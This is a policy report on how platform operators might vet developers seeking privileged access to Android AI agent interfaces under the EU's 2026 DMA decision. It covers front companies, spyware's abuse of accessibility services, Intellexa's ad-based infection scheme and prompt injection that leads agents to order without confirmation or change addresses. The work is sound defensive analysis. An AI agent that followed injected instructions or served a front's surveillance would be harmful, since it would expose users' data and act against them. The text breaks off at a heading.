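# Vetting third parties for privileged access to AI agent interfaces when applicants may be front companies

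## What agent interfaces expose and why a front would apply

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions. On a phone or computer, it does this through an agent interface, a software connection that lets it read data or take actions on a device or service. Any programmer may use some of these interfaces. Others give such deep access to the device that the platform operator (the company that controls the interface) restricts them to developers it has approved. Using a restricted interface is called privileged access. Vetting is the operator's whole decision about whether to approve an applicant, based on the applicant's identity, ownership, purpose, competence and record.

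On Android, the most powerful agent interfaces have so far served Google's own assistant, Gemini, and other assistants that phone makers preinstall. In July 2026, the European Commission decided that Google must open these interfaces to rival AI services. Outside companies will therefore apply for access, and some may do so on behalf of a party they conceal. How much such an applicant could gain depends on what the interfaces expose.

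### How an agent carries out an errand

An agent can operate an app using screenshots. The developer tutorial *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (2026) describes a loop in which the model receives a screenshot and a goal, then returns an instruction such as a click at certain coordinates. Other software performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Android's framework for this, called Computer Control, works without changes to the app.

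Alternatively, the app can offer the agent a list of functions. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes a scheme in which an app's developer declares functions such as "create note" or "send message", Android indexes them, and the agent picks one that fits the request and fills in the details. If a user asks for the noodle recipe in Lisa's email to go on the shopping list, the agent calls a search function in the email app, extracts the ingredients, and calls a second function in the list app. This route is narrower because the developer chooses what to expose, but a function that searches email can still be used to read a mailbox. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presented screen automation as the way to cover apps without such integration, starting with food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing in the United States and Korea.

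Ordering dinner through screen automation shows how much information an agent handles. The table below follows the process described in Google's *Android Computer Control* guide for developers and its help page for users, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. The examples of what a delivery app displays are typical.

| Step | What the agent can see | What the agent can do |
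|---|---|---|
| The user asks for "the usual" from a restaurant | The request, plus whatever the assistant already holds about the user | Ask for details and draw up a plan |
| Android asks the user to allow automation | Which apps the user has approved | Request a session covering up to six apps |
| The agent opens the delivery app in a virtual display | Anything the app shows, such as past orders and a saved home address | Take screenshots, tap, swipe and type |
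| The agent fills the cart | Dishes, prices, delivery details | Add or remove items, change the address |
| Checkout | The order summary and the payment screen | Hand over to the user, or press the button itself |
| The food is on its way | The driver's name and messages | Write to the driver |

Google tells Gemini users in its privacy pages that the screenshots "can include any info visible in the app" and that trained reviewers look at them if the user has left activity-saving on.

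Android enforces some of the limits on what an assistant can do, but others depend on the assistant itself. The app runs in a separate window, and according to Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Gemini can reach only a few apps from there and not the rest of the phone. Android checks the permission, shows the consent dialog, caps the session at six apps and supplies the separate display. By Google's account, Gemini itself pauses before a password or a payment, asks for confirmation before a change of address and refuses prohibited tasks. The developer guide likewise describes handing control back to the user as something the assistant "can" do. Another company's assistant with the same permission would not automatically have these safeguards. A platform operator that grants the permission is therefore trusting the developer to supply part of the protection,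 so it has to care who the developer is.

Vetting must also assess the developer's competence. Even an honest developer's agent can be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes instructions in an app, email or web page for its user's. Google's examples include an agent that places an order without confirmation or changes the delivery address.

Ordering dinner is a mild case because the user requests the task and it has a clear end. Other Android features let an assistant offer help unasked, for instance by showing a flight number when the user's partner asks about it in a message. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page explains that the assistant does this by using the screen's contents and sensor data such as location, with the user's consent. Such an agent has to monitor this data more or less continuously. On computers, the exposure is different.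 Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* notes that the agent's browser keeps cookies containing the user's sign-in details for later sessions, and a related Gemini feature on Apple's desktop computers can edit local files in folders the user has connected.

### The precedent of accessibility features

Android's accessibility services already have nearly the same powers as those in the table above, but without a model that plans. They exist so that people with disabilities can use a phone, for example through a screen reader. Google's *Create an accessibility service* explains that such a service runs in the background, inspects what is on the screen, and can press buttons, scroll and swipe for the user.

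Criminals were early to exploit Android's accessibility feature. *Kindness is a Risky Business*, a 2019 study that combined code review with a large scan of apps, found widespread misuse, which it attributed partly to Android not restricting the purposes for which an app could use the feature. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) published an internal Google ranking from 2022 of the ways malware authors abuse Android. Accessibility ranked second of fourteen, behind dynamic code loading (fetching new code while an app runs). The ranking was published without the underlying counts, but outside research also suggests that accessibility abuse is common. *DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9,850 pieces of accessibility malware and extracted 215 distinct targets, each facing 13.9 abuse routines on average.

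The fraud is simple. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Accessibility Features*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes malware that puts a fake login page over the real one and sends off whatever the user types. It also describes malware that records text as the user enters it.

Spyware also uses accessibility services. In Serbia, a program known as NoviSpyAccess used them to gain what SHARE Foundation's *NoviSpy exposed* calls "near-total control over the device", including screenshots, camera, notifications and location. Amnesty International's *Serbia* report describes an activist whose phone was infected with NoviSpy during an interview at the offices of the BIA, the country's security agency. Amnesty recovered and decrypted data the spyware had collected, including screenshots of email accounts and of Signal and WhatsApp messages. Encrypting messages in transit doesn't stop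 spyware from capturing them on the screen. In Italy, researchers at the non-profit Osservatorio Nessuno exposed Morpheus, spyware with links to an Italian surveillance firm. EDRi's *Inside Italy’s low-cost spyware economy* describes how this cheaper kind of spyware works. The internet provider slows the target's connection, the target installs an app that promises to fix it, and the app then abuses accessibility services.

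Google has been restricting the use of Android's accessibility API after what Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* describes as years of abuse by banking trojans. Google's Play store policy, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, now forbids apps to use the API to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Tools made for people with disabilities are exempt, but general assistants do not count as such tools. Google (2025) gave 28 January 2026 as the effective date and argued that apps that do this can get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. In Android 17's strictest security mode, which users must switch on, only apps labelled as accessibility tools keep access to the API, according to Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026).

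Any company, honest or not, that wants to sell an Android agent through Play therefore needs one of the new agent interfaces. The accessibility record shows that fraudsters and spyware makers want these powers and know how to use them, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would go to the trouble of applying. Accessibility malware has to trick each victim, but its makers don't need anyone's approval for the deeper access. An attacker with an approved agent would have a name on file, could reach only a limited set of apps, and would risk losing all access at once if the operator revoked it. But users would consent willingly, the agent would act in the background by design, and if its model ran on a remote server, it would routinely send screenshots there, so theft would look much like normal operation. For some attackers these advantages outweigh the drawbacks, while others would probably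 still find the old tricks easier.

### Fronts, shell companies and cases that resemble them

A front is a company or person that applies on behalf of a party it conceals. A shell company is a legal entity with little or no business of its own. People often use the terms interchangeably, which causes trouble in vetting. Many shell companies are lawful. A business might create one to hold a patent or prepare a merger, and will say who owns it when asked. But a front may have staff, an office, paying customers and a working app. A check for signs such as no employees, no revenue or a mail-drop address will therefore flag many lawful shells and miss a well-built front.

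Three other situations can look like a front from outside:

- **An honest company that someone later buys.** A small translation-app maker obtains access truthfully, and eighteen months later a spyware vendor acquires it. Nothing in the original application was false, so no check at that stage could have caught it. The company turns into a front only when the buyer starts to hide behind its name.
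- **An honest company that its client deceives.** The owners and papers are all genuine. The company takes a contract to build or run something with its access, and the client lies about what it is for.
- **A stolen identity.** The applicant uses the name and documents of a real company or person who knows nothing about it. Here the named party is a victim, and the operator should warn it, not ban it.

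### Who would apply, and what access is worth to them

Fronts also differ by who is behind them. The ordering below, by budget and patience, is inferred from what each kind of adversary wants, not from measured spending.

A repeat scammer wants to take money quickly from many phones and expects to lose each account. Applying pays if p × V > c, where p is the chance of admission, V is what the scammer can take before removal, and c is the cost of one application. In an invented example, if a company registration and a set of papers cost $500 and one application in ten succeeds, each admission costs $5,000 on average, and the scheme fails if the operator usually catches the abuse before the scammer has taken that much. But the scammer can keep applying, and twenty independent attempts at the same odds give an 88% chance of at least one admission, unless the operator recognises the same people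 behind the new names. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) cites an estimate of $442 billion lost to scams in a year. Kleidermacher and Liderman are Google executives arguing against parts of the EU decision, and the figure covers scams of every kind, so it indicates the size of the trade, not how much an agent interface would be worth to scammers.

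A commercial spyware vendor, such as Intellexa, sells surveillance of chosen people, mostly to governments. Paganini (2026), in *New Android spyware Morpheus linked to Italian surveillance firm*, reported strong demand from police and intelligence agencies. Surveillance of a handful of phones can justify the expense of a front, so the vendor can pay for lawyers and a plausible product, behave well for months, and will not be put off by a higher application fee. Approved access would spare it the awkward step in the Morpheus scheme of staging a network fault, which needs an internet provider's help. However, the target has to install the approved assistant, so access is most useful to a front whose product is popular or easy to press on someone.

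State-linked organisations and barred companies have the longest time horizons. An intelligence service can run a real business for years before using it, and need never recover the cost. It also has options other than a front, as in the Serbian case, where the security agency had the activist in its own building. A barred company, one that sanctions or the operator's rules exclude, may want access to the market, or to the stronger model capabilities that some AI developers release only to approved users, and may have no wish to harm users. Its front could run a decent assistant and never misuse a screenshot, so it could be detected only through its ownership, not by monitoring for misconduct.

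### Rogers's warning to the European Commission

The most direct statement that spyware vendors would take this route comes from David Rogers, who runs the security firm Copper Horse and formerly chaired the Fraud and Security Group of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. In his 13 May 2026 response to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for Alphabet to ensure interoperability with Android* (2026), he wrote that spyware companies will stop at nothing and that their methods include "setting up front companies, falsifying documentation". He added that they target small suppliers with useful access, sometimes sign legitimate contracts with firms that do not realise what they are part of, and subvert accessibility features because these allow screen-reading and clicking. In his view, they "will certainly seek to abuse third party access" under the proposed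 measures.

Rogers's submission is expert testimony based on about 27 years in mobile security. It names no front company and gives no counts, and he offered to go through the measures one by one with the Commission instead of doing so in writing. He is also not a disinterested witness. In a later blog post, *When good intentions facilitate the really bad guys*, Rogers (2026) disclosed that he works with Google among many other companies, though he said this was not his motive. Google's executives later quoted him in their August post, which he also signed. Rogers's blog post was a reply to George Colville, a policy analyst at the Open Markets Institute Europe, who had called security objections of this kind "weakly substantiated".

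Colville has a point about the paperwork, but parts of Rogers's testimony have independent support. The NoviSpy and Morpheus cases confirm that spyware makers exploit accessibility features much as he says. Neither spyware program reached a phone through a front that had applied for privileged access, so his testimony is the only evidence here for that tactic. It is enough to justify designing checks with fronts in mind, but it doesn't show how many to expect.

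### The four questions

Whoever does the vetting has four questions to answer, and each kind of deception gets past a different one:

1. **Does the applicant exist?** A stolen identity produces a false yes, because the company is real and the person applying is not from it.
2. **Who controls it?** This is the question a front is built to survive, and often the only one that will expose a barred company's well-behaved proxy.
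3. **What will it do with the access?** A deceived contractor answers this sincerely and wrongly.
4. **Is it still doing that?** A company that changes hands after approval passes everything else, as does a patient adversary that waits.

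## Deciding which interfaces need vetting and who decides

Vetting takes staff and time and holds up honest developers, so a platform operator has to choose which interfaces justify it. For each interface it has four main options. It can keep the interface for its own agent, admit partners it has picked, certify anyone who meets published criteria, or let any app ask the user for permission. The EU decision on Android mixes certification with user permission, and much of the dispute over it is about which features should fall under each.

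### Four ways to control access

When an operator reserves an interface for its own agent, no third party can apply for access, so the operator doesn't have to screen for front companies. It also designs every safeguard itself. For example, Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says that users can switch whole AI features on or off, and that Gemini automates a task only when they tell it to. The drawback is that rival assistants can't compete on equal terms. The European Commission puts Android's share of European mobile users at around 60% and objects that many key features are "almost exclusively available to Gemini". Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that only regulation will give rivals access equivalent to the operator's, because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

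Google would rather extend access through partners. Its security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman defend the present arrangement, in which phone makers build in assistants from AI developers they have vetted. A company choosing a partner can ask for audited accounts and the names of investors, visit the office, spend six months deciding, and decline because something felt wrong. That probably makes partnership the hardest of the four routes for a front company to get through. It is also the easiest for an operator to abuse, since the operator may be refusing a competitor and doesn't have to explain why. A two-person company with a good product but no contacts might never get a meeting.

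Certification against published criteria deals with some of this. Developers know what to prepare and, if the operator turns them down, can argue that they met the criteria. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing from April, proposed a two-tier version in which everyone gets the access ordinary apps have, and only developers certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components, get deep system access. But a front company can also read the criteria and prepare to meet them. Published criteria also favour what an assessor can test, such as whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page. An investigator's sense that a company's story is implausible is much harder to turn into a criterion.

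If any app may ask the user for access, no competitor can block the developer. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) is hostile to the EU decision but fairly presents the case for this approach, which is that the phone belongs to the user and that personal computers have traditionally worked this way. It adds that many people's computers are cluttered with background software they could not name. The nearest precedent on phones is Android's accessibility services, which have a discouraging record of abuse.

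Apple has suggested changing the interface instead of vetting applicants. According to MacRumors (2026), Apple wanted outside assistants to work safely through a "Trusted System Agent" and complained that EU regulators would accept none of its proposals. If such an intermediary kept most of a user's data away from the outside developer, the developer's identity would matter less. But Daring Fireball, which is sympathetic to Apple on this issue, notes that Apple has published no technical details, so outsiders can't judge whether the agent would do this.

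Ashwini Rao, co-founder of the security company Eydle, suggests in a statement quoted by Kleidermacher and Liderman that an interface's risk depends on the level of access, the scope of the data and the type of action. It also matters how many of the limits Android enforces and how many it leaves to the assistant. Screen automation is risky on all these counts, while dimming the display carries little risk. On this reasoning, an operator would vet developers for screen automation and let users decide who can dim the display, though the Commission drew its line somewhat differently.

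### What the Commission decided in July 2026

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that places duties on the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires Google to let other developers work with the features that Android controls, effectively and free of charge. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this duty requires for AI services. It published draft measures in April, took comments until 13 May, and adopted its decision on 16 July. Such a decision is binding, but it does not find that Google broke the law and carries no fine, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

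The decision covers 11 features. The European Commission lets Google set eligibility conditions for five of them, the restricted features, "in view of the sensitive nature" of what they expose.

| Feature | What an AI service can do with it | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-press of the home button | Open when the user holds the button, and offer help based on context | No |
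| Always-on hotword detection | Wake at a spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Centralised access to apps' data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer unprompted help based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
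| Structured on-device integration | Call functions in other apps, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness, do-not-disturb and Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use the Google AI models already installed on the phone | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
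| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that goes through the measures by paragraph number, counts 12 features. The difference seems to come from access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, which the Commission includes under structured integration.

An app still needs the user's consent to use the six unrestricted features, and its developer must still comply with EU data protection and product security law. Google also keeps a general right under Article 6(7) to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system. But it has no scheme for certifying developers before they get access to these features.

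According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission added the restricted tier after the April draft. Apple and David Rogers, the mobile security expert who warned the Commission about front companies, were therefore objecting to a draft without this tier.

#### The eligibility conditions

Wolters Kluwer's account of paragraph 125 lists three groups of conditions that an AI service must satisfy to become a "Qualified AI assistant". First, the service must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously. Second, it must be "adequately hardened" against attacks specific to agents. Third, to count as reputable, the developer must show that it keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities and has procedures for monitoring its assistant's resilience.

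These categories are too broad to serve as tests. Google has to turn them into criteria that are transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and the European Commission forbids it from adding commercial requirements. Someone will have to decide, for instance, how many prompt-injection attacks can succeed against an assistant before it no longer counts as hardened.

A spyware vendor could set up a front company in a respectable capital and build a working assistant that uses a leading AI developer's model for advanced reasoning. The company could have a security laboratory test the product against prompt injection, fix what the laboratory finds, and hire a competent security officer to follow the research and write the monitoring procedures. It would then honestly meet every condition that Wolters Kluwer describes. The assistant would be hard for outsiders to hijack, which would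 help the vendor keep the screenshots for itself.

A careless or incompetent developer would find the conditions much harder to meet, and so would a scammer with only a few hundred dollars to spend on each attempt. The conditions are therefore useful, because they raise the cost of applying and keep out assistants that third parties could take over. But they do little to distinguish a competent honest company from a competent dishonest one.

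Services that don't use AI can also request the restricted features through a separate process. Wolters Kluwer calls these "Qualified Services", under paragraph 137. Google would need to apply similar standards to both routes, since otherwise a front company would describe its product to fit the easier one.

#### Certifiers and deadlines

The European Commission says that independent third parties, called Trusted Certification Authorities in the measures, will certify assistants "along with Google". A developer that distrusts Google could then apply to another certifier, but so could an applicant that has already been refused. The certifiers would therefore need to tell one another which applicants they had refused and who was behind them.

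Google must publish draft terms for the programme by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and outside parties can comment. The final terms are due by 1 May 2027, and Google must accept applications from that date. Most of the features must work in the Android 18 release, by 1 August 2027. The deadline for detecting hotwords for several assistants at once is a year later.

The assessor has four weeks from receiving an application to decide on it. A developer that applies on 1 May should have an answer by 29 May, and one that wants to launch on 1 August has to apply by about 4 July. Many developers will probably apply in those first nine weeks, when the assessors have the least experience. Four weeks may be enough to attack an assistant in a laboratory and read its documentation, but it is a short time to trace a company through three foreign registers, and a front company can choose countries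 where register requests take longer. Much will depend on whether the final terms let an assessor refuse an application because an answer is missing, or pause the four-week period while waiting for one.

#### Phone makers and app developers

Phone makers have a say alongside Google and the certifiers. They currently choose which assistants to build in, and the European Commission leaves them free to preinstall apps and customise Android, provided that they don't impede interoperability. The interoperability obligation covers Android phones from every manufacturer. So a phone maker can presumably still pick its partners, but it can't deny a certified assistant access to the restricted features over doubts about the company.

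An assistant can use centralised data and structured functions only if the other app's developer has chosen to make them available to AI services. Daring Fireball tentatively reads this choice as all or nothing, so that a messaging app could not open itself to Gemini and refuse every other assistant. If that reading is right, a messaging company that opened its app would be relying on Google's certification for every assistant it didn't know. Developers have less choice about screen automation, because it works without any change to their apps.

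### Whether any condition reaches the applicant's owners

None of the conditions that Wolters Kluwer describes concerns who owns or controls the applicant, and the European Commission's summary mentions only privacy, security and integrity standards. The measures may still contain such a condition, because Wolters Kluwer quotes only parts of paragraph 125, and a requirement that a developer be reputable could be read to cover its owners. But the examples of reputability that Wolters Kluwer quotes are about technical diligence, which a front company could also show.

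There is a decent case that Google could add an ownership condition when it writes the terms. A rule that every applicant must name the people who ultimately own or control it, with documents, would apply to all developers alike. An assessor could check the answers against company registers, which is more objective than judging reputation. The rule would also be hard to call a commercial requirement, because it does not concern price or business model.

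The case against comes from the Commission's own earlier reasoning. In a March 2025 decision, it told Apple how to open iPhone features to makers of watches, headphones and other connected devices. In passages that Wolters Kluwer quotes, the Commission held that Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system, and that the legislator had considered and rejected cybersecurity and user data protection as separate justifications. It also held that a gatekeeper can't refuse others because it doesn't trust them, since trust is subjective and nobody outside can verify it.

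By that standard, Google's position would depend on the kind of front. A spyware vendor using a false name directly threatens the system and its users, so a rule designed to expose it looks like protection of integrity. Refusing a barred company's well-behaved proxy is harder to justify, because the hidden owner does not harm Android's integrity. Sanctions law might forbid Google to deal with that owner anyway, but if only Google's own rules exclude the company, Article 6(7) may give Google no ground for refusing access.

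Google does have a helpful precedent in the decision on search data issued the same day. According to the European Commission, Google may assess before sharing any search data whether "a specific third party" poses serious cybersecurity and data protection risks. So the Commission accepts that the recipient's identity can matter. A mailbox that an agent has already copied is as hard to recover as search data that has been shared, even though Google can switch off an app's access to a feature.

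### Google's three objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman welcome the qualification process in principle, but they complain that it leaves out dangerous features, that users can bypass it, and that outsiders will run part of it. Google has an obvious commercial interest in all three complaints, but each could be right or wrong regardless of the others.

#### Sensor access without certification

They call it "alarming" that any app may access the microphone, camera and screen streams that the Commission groups as ambient data. They say this gives unvetted apps "continuous, hidden background access" to data that malware authors covet.

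The word "hidden" is disputable, because the European Commission grants outside services this access under the same conditions of consent and awareness that apply to Google's own. If Android warns the user while a Google service is listening, it can give the same warning for a rival. Ordinary apps can already ask for the microphone and camera, so some of that risk existed before the decision.

Even so, Google seems to have the better argument. A warning is most useful when the microphone has no reason to be on, but an always-available assistant always has a reason to use it. Background execution, another unrestricted feature, would let the app keep running while the user does something else. Microphone access and background execution together are close to what a spyware vendor would want. Yet Google may require certification from a developer whose assistant turns off Bluetooth. Its restrictions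 don't seem to be based on how much data each feature exposes.

In its public explanation, the Commission refers only to the sensitivity of "some of the features", and Wolters Kluwer noted in July that the Commission had issued the measures before publishing its full reasoning. The Commission may still have had good reasons. Perhaps it thought that Android's existing permissions handle sensors well enough, while the restricted features need controls that do not exist yet.

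#### The user's way around certification

Google's objection to the certification bypass could matter even more for front companies. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that the measures require Google to let users grant features such as screen automation to any app, certified or not. The Commission's question-and-answer page describes user consent as a safeguard on top of certification and doesn't mention a bypass.

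If the executives describe the measure correctly, a front company that was refused could still gain access by persuading users to grant it themselves. For example, a caller could claim to be from the victim's bank, say that a thief is emptying the account, and talk the victim through the settings that give a "security assistant" control of the screen. The caller would not need a certificate. Nor would a spyware vendor with a dozen targets, if it could get each of them to follow instructions once. The makers of the Morpheus spyware relied on this kind of cooperation.

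A bypass still has value. Without one, Google and the certifiers would decide which agents people may run on phones they own, and a researcher could not try out an experimental assistant. Any certification scheme will also wrongly refuse some companies, which without a bypass could not reach even the customers who wanted their agents.

How much harm the switch does would depend on its design. If it appeared in an ordinary pop-up, it would undo most of the benefit of certification. If it took a day to work and Android blocked it during phone calls, it would barely inconvenience a patient enthusiast and would stop most scams that depend on panic. It would do less against a spyware vendor, which can wait a day. Certification would then mainly deny a front company the appearance of approval and an easy route to millions of users. Losing those would matter a lot to a scammer but might not matter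 to a spyware vendor with twelve targets.

#### Google's power over the outside certifiers

Kleidermacher and Liderman say that apps could gain restricted features through an outside certifier "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want Google to use outside assessments but keep the final review. Daring Fireball goes further, claiming that the decision allows Google no checks or oversight over third-party assistants.

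Daring Fireball's claim is wrong for the five restricted features, where the Commission expressly lets Google set conditions and certify. Google's narrower claim is also hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's reading of paragraph 134. On that reading, Google has considerable oversight because it approves each certification authority, can revoke any certification, and appoints the body that hears appeals.

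The two accounts would fit together if Google had power over the certifiers but no say when one of them approves a particular app. "Without any oversight" would then exaggerate a real limit. Wolters Kluwer's version deserves more weight because it ties each power to a numbered paragraph, while the executives cite no provision and were arguing for a change. But it leaves open whether Google may later drop a certifier that keeps admitting bad applicants. Without that power, Google's approval of certifiers would be of little use, and the accounts of paragraph 134 don't mention it.

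Both designs have merits. Google sees attacks across all of Android, so it may recognise a signing key or server address that a laboratory, which sees only one application at a time, has never seen. But a final review by Google would give the last decision to the company that makes Gemini, which outside certifiers are meant to prevent. As a compromise, Google could send warnings and evidence to the certifier, which would then decide and give reasons.

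Twelve outside experts signed the Google post, and at least four of them work for testing or certification companies: DEKRA, Applus+, SGS and TrustCB. These companies know this work well and might also be candidates to do it, so not all the signatories are disinterested, though that does not discredit their call for closer consultation with security specialists.

### Apple's objections

Apple (2026) filed its response on 13 May, the last day of the consultation. It called the draft's privacy and security risks "unjustifiable" and grouped them into four categories: accidental or unauthorised recording by voice-activated assistants, access to data, actions in apps and the system, and conflict with EU cybersecurity rules. Apple had no direct stake in Android, but it had good reason to expect similar demands for the iPhone.

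Part of this is a case for vetting, which the Commission's final decision partly addresses. Certification is now allowed for all three features that let an assistant act on apps or on the system, and for two of the three that supply it with context. The decision does less to address the concern about voice activation, because hotword detection remains open to uncertified assistants, and in time several of them may listen for their own phrases at once.

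Apple has also stressed publicly that attackers can hijack an AI system and make it steal passwords or alter files. That risk is a reason to test an agent's resistance to attack, as the eligibility conditions now require. Such testing doesn't address the risk of a malicious developer, who already controls the agent and has no need to hijack it.

### The complaint that certification favours Google

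Other critics think the Commission gave Google too much. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly those a rival assistant needs most, since they let it perceive what is going on and act on it. Google writes the certification criteria, and until a rival is certified, it can't match Gemini where Gemini is strongest.

According to the analysis, this is hard to reconcile with the 2025 Apple decision, in which the Commission declared that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". The analysis considers two explanations. The Commission may believe that Google can screen for integrity without adding friction, which Wolters Kluwer doubts. Or it may regard AI agents as inherently riskier than headphones and watches. The second explanation is quite plausible, because an AI agent, unlike a watch, can read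 its user's email and act on it.

A related complaint is that compliance is hard to supervise. If an app must be able to call a particular function, the Commission can test whether the call works. It can't test in the same way whether an assistant is "adequately hardened", so it will have to review human judgements one at a time. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* had already pointed out that the April draft lacked measurable targets like the speed and bandwidth figures Apple had to meet. The final measures also reduce what outsiders can see. Google must supply a publishable version of its final report on each feature. It must do the same for its other reports only if the Commission asks.

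Discretion helps catch front companies that have studied the rules, because an assessor who may act on an odd pattern can catch things that no checklist anticipated. But a competitor with the same discretion can use it to delay rivals, and an honest applicant would see the same vague request for more information whether the assessor was suspicious or stalling. Independent certifiers, written reasons and an appeal reduce that danger, though the appeal would inspire more confidence if Google did not appoint the body that hears it.

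The criticism may also apply to only a few companies. Daring Fireball predicts that no major assistant will adopt the new interfaces, because they will exist only on Android and only in the EU. It notes that the same law made Apple allow other browser engines on the iPhone, and says it knows of no company that has used one there. If the major companies don't apply, the applicants will mostly be smaller companies with short histories, which are the hardest to tell from fronts.

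### User consent as a substitute for vetting

The Commission relies on consent for all 11 features, and for six of them consent is almost the only thing protecting the user's data from an app. Rao objects, in the post by Kleidermacher and Liderman, that people tire of being asked. She expects agents to make this far worse because their tasks are continuous and have many steps. An agent could ask only once instead of at every step, but it would then get very broad permission.

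Research on agent permissions gives some idea of how far software could ease that burden. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Yuhao Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 205 people's permission decisions and a model trained to predict them. People's choices depended on the context, but each person was fairly consistent within a given context. The model's predictions matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when it was most confident. Without a record of a person's earlier choices, the match rate fell to 66.9%.

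These results are good for a convenience feature but poor for a security barrier. At 85.1% accuracy, an assistant that faced 20 such decisions a day would get about three wrong. It would get about a third wrong for a new user, and someone who has just installed a front company's app most needs protection at that stage. An operator could reduce errors by letting the software answer only when it is confident and asking the user about the rest, but this would bring back some of the prompts.

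The larger limitation is that the percentages measure how often a prediction matches what the person would have chosen, whether or not that choice was safe. Suppose someone lets a travel assistant read her email because she believes an ordinary start-up runs it. A perfect model of her preferences would grant the permission even if the start-up belonged to a surveillance company. The study examined which data people are willing to let agents use, and did not test whether they can recognise a developer that conceals its owner.

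Users probably can't tell from a consent screen who is behind an assistant. The screen shows a product's name and the data it wants, and a front company can choose any name it likes. Adding the registered owner would help a few journalists and activists who have reason to look it up, but most people would learn only that one company they had never heard of belongs to another. Consent can still limit the damage, because a user who gives an assistant access only to a food delivery app keeps her messages out of its reach, whoever owns it. It is therefore sensible to let users decide how much an assistant can see, but someone else has to find out who is behind it.

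### The court case

On 28 September 2026, Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26). *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals* (2026), in The News International, reported that Google was also contesting the search data decision. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, still listed the Android decision as under appeal in early December.

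Under EU law, a decision stays in force during an action for annulment unless the court suspends it. Without a suspension, Google has to publish its draft terms by 1 February 2027, even if the case is still pending. If the court later struck out only the user bypass or the role of outside certifiers, Google would have more control over who gets access. If it annulled the whole decision, Google could go back to reserving the interfaces for Gemini and for partners that it and the phone makers choose, at least until the Commission adopted a new decision.

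## How front companies have gained access before

There is no public case of a front company gaining privileged access to an agent interface. But advertising exchanges, Apple, Google's app store and mobile phone operators have all let surveillance companies, or companies working with them, do things that an ordinary customer could not.

For each case, an operator would want to know what access the company sought, who applied, what the gatekeeper checked, what it missed, who found out, and how long the access lasted. Investigators rarely establish all of this. What the gatekeeper checked is usually missing, because the gatekeeper has little reason to publish it. The cases are also a skewed sample, because every one of these companies was caught. Fronts that a careful assessor turned away, or that still have access, leave no public trace.

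### Intellexa's advertising companies

Intellexa sells Predator, spyware that gives its operator access to a phone's messages, files, camera and microphone. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), which draws on leaked company documents and training videos, explains why Intellexa would want to buy advertisements. Predator relies almost entirely on the target opening a link to a page that attacks the phone's browser. If the target ignores the link, the attack fails, and a suspicious target may give the link to a forensic laboratory.

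Intellexa therefore designed several ways to make the phone open the link by itself. Two of them, Mars and Jupiter, insert the link into the target's web traffic. This requires help from an internet provider or mobile operator, and it has become harder as websites have adopted encryption. Aladdin uses advertising instead, so it doesn't need a provider to tamper with the traffic.

Aladdin exploits the way websites sell advertising space. When someone opens a page, an exchange auctions the advertising slot while the page loads and tells bidders something about the viewer. The winner's advertisement, which can contain code, then appears. According to the leaked documents, an Aladdin operator would get the target's current internet address, for instance from a mobile carrier in its own country, and bid for the slots shown to that address. Amnesty International reports that seeing the advertisement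 was supposed to be enough to infect the phone. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web*, summarising earlier press reports on documents from 2022, instead describes bait such as fake job offers that infected the phone when the target interacted with them. The accounts may differ because the design changed or because the documents covered more than one version.

So Intellexa needed an account with permission to bid for individual viewers and send them code. Because it was under US sanctions, it could hardly ask for one in its own name.

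#### What Google states

In a December 2025 statement reproduced in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025), Google says that it and its partners identified "the companies Intellexa created to infiltrate the advertising ecosystem". The partners then shut the companies' accounts. Google had seen a few Intellexa customers use malicious advertisements to profile people and redirect chosen targets to servers that attacked their phones.

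This is good evidence that a spyware vendor has used fronts to enter a commercial platform. David Rogers asserted this in his warning to the European Commission but gave no example. However, the statement doesn't name the companies or the platforms, describe what anyone checked when the accounts were opened, or specify how long they stayed open. Google says only that Intellexa had become more involved in advertising since early 2025.

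#### What Recorded Future infers

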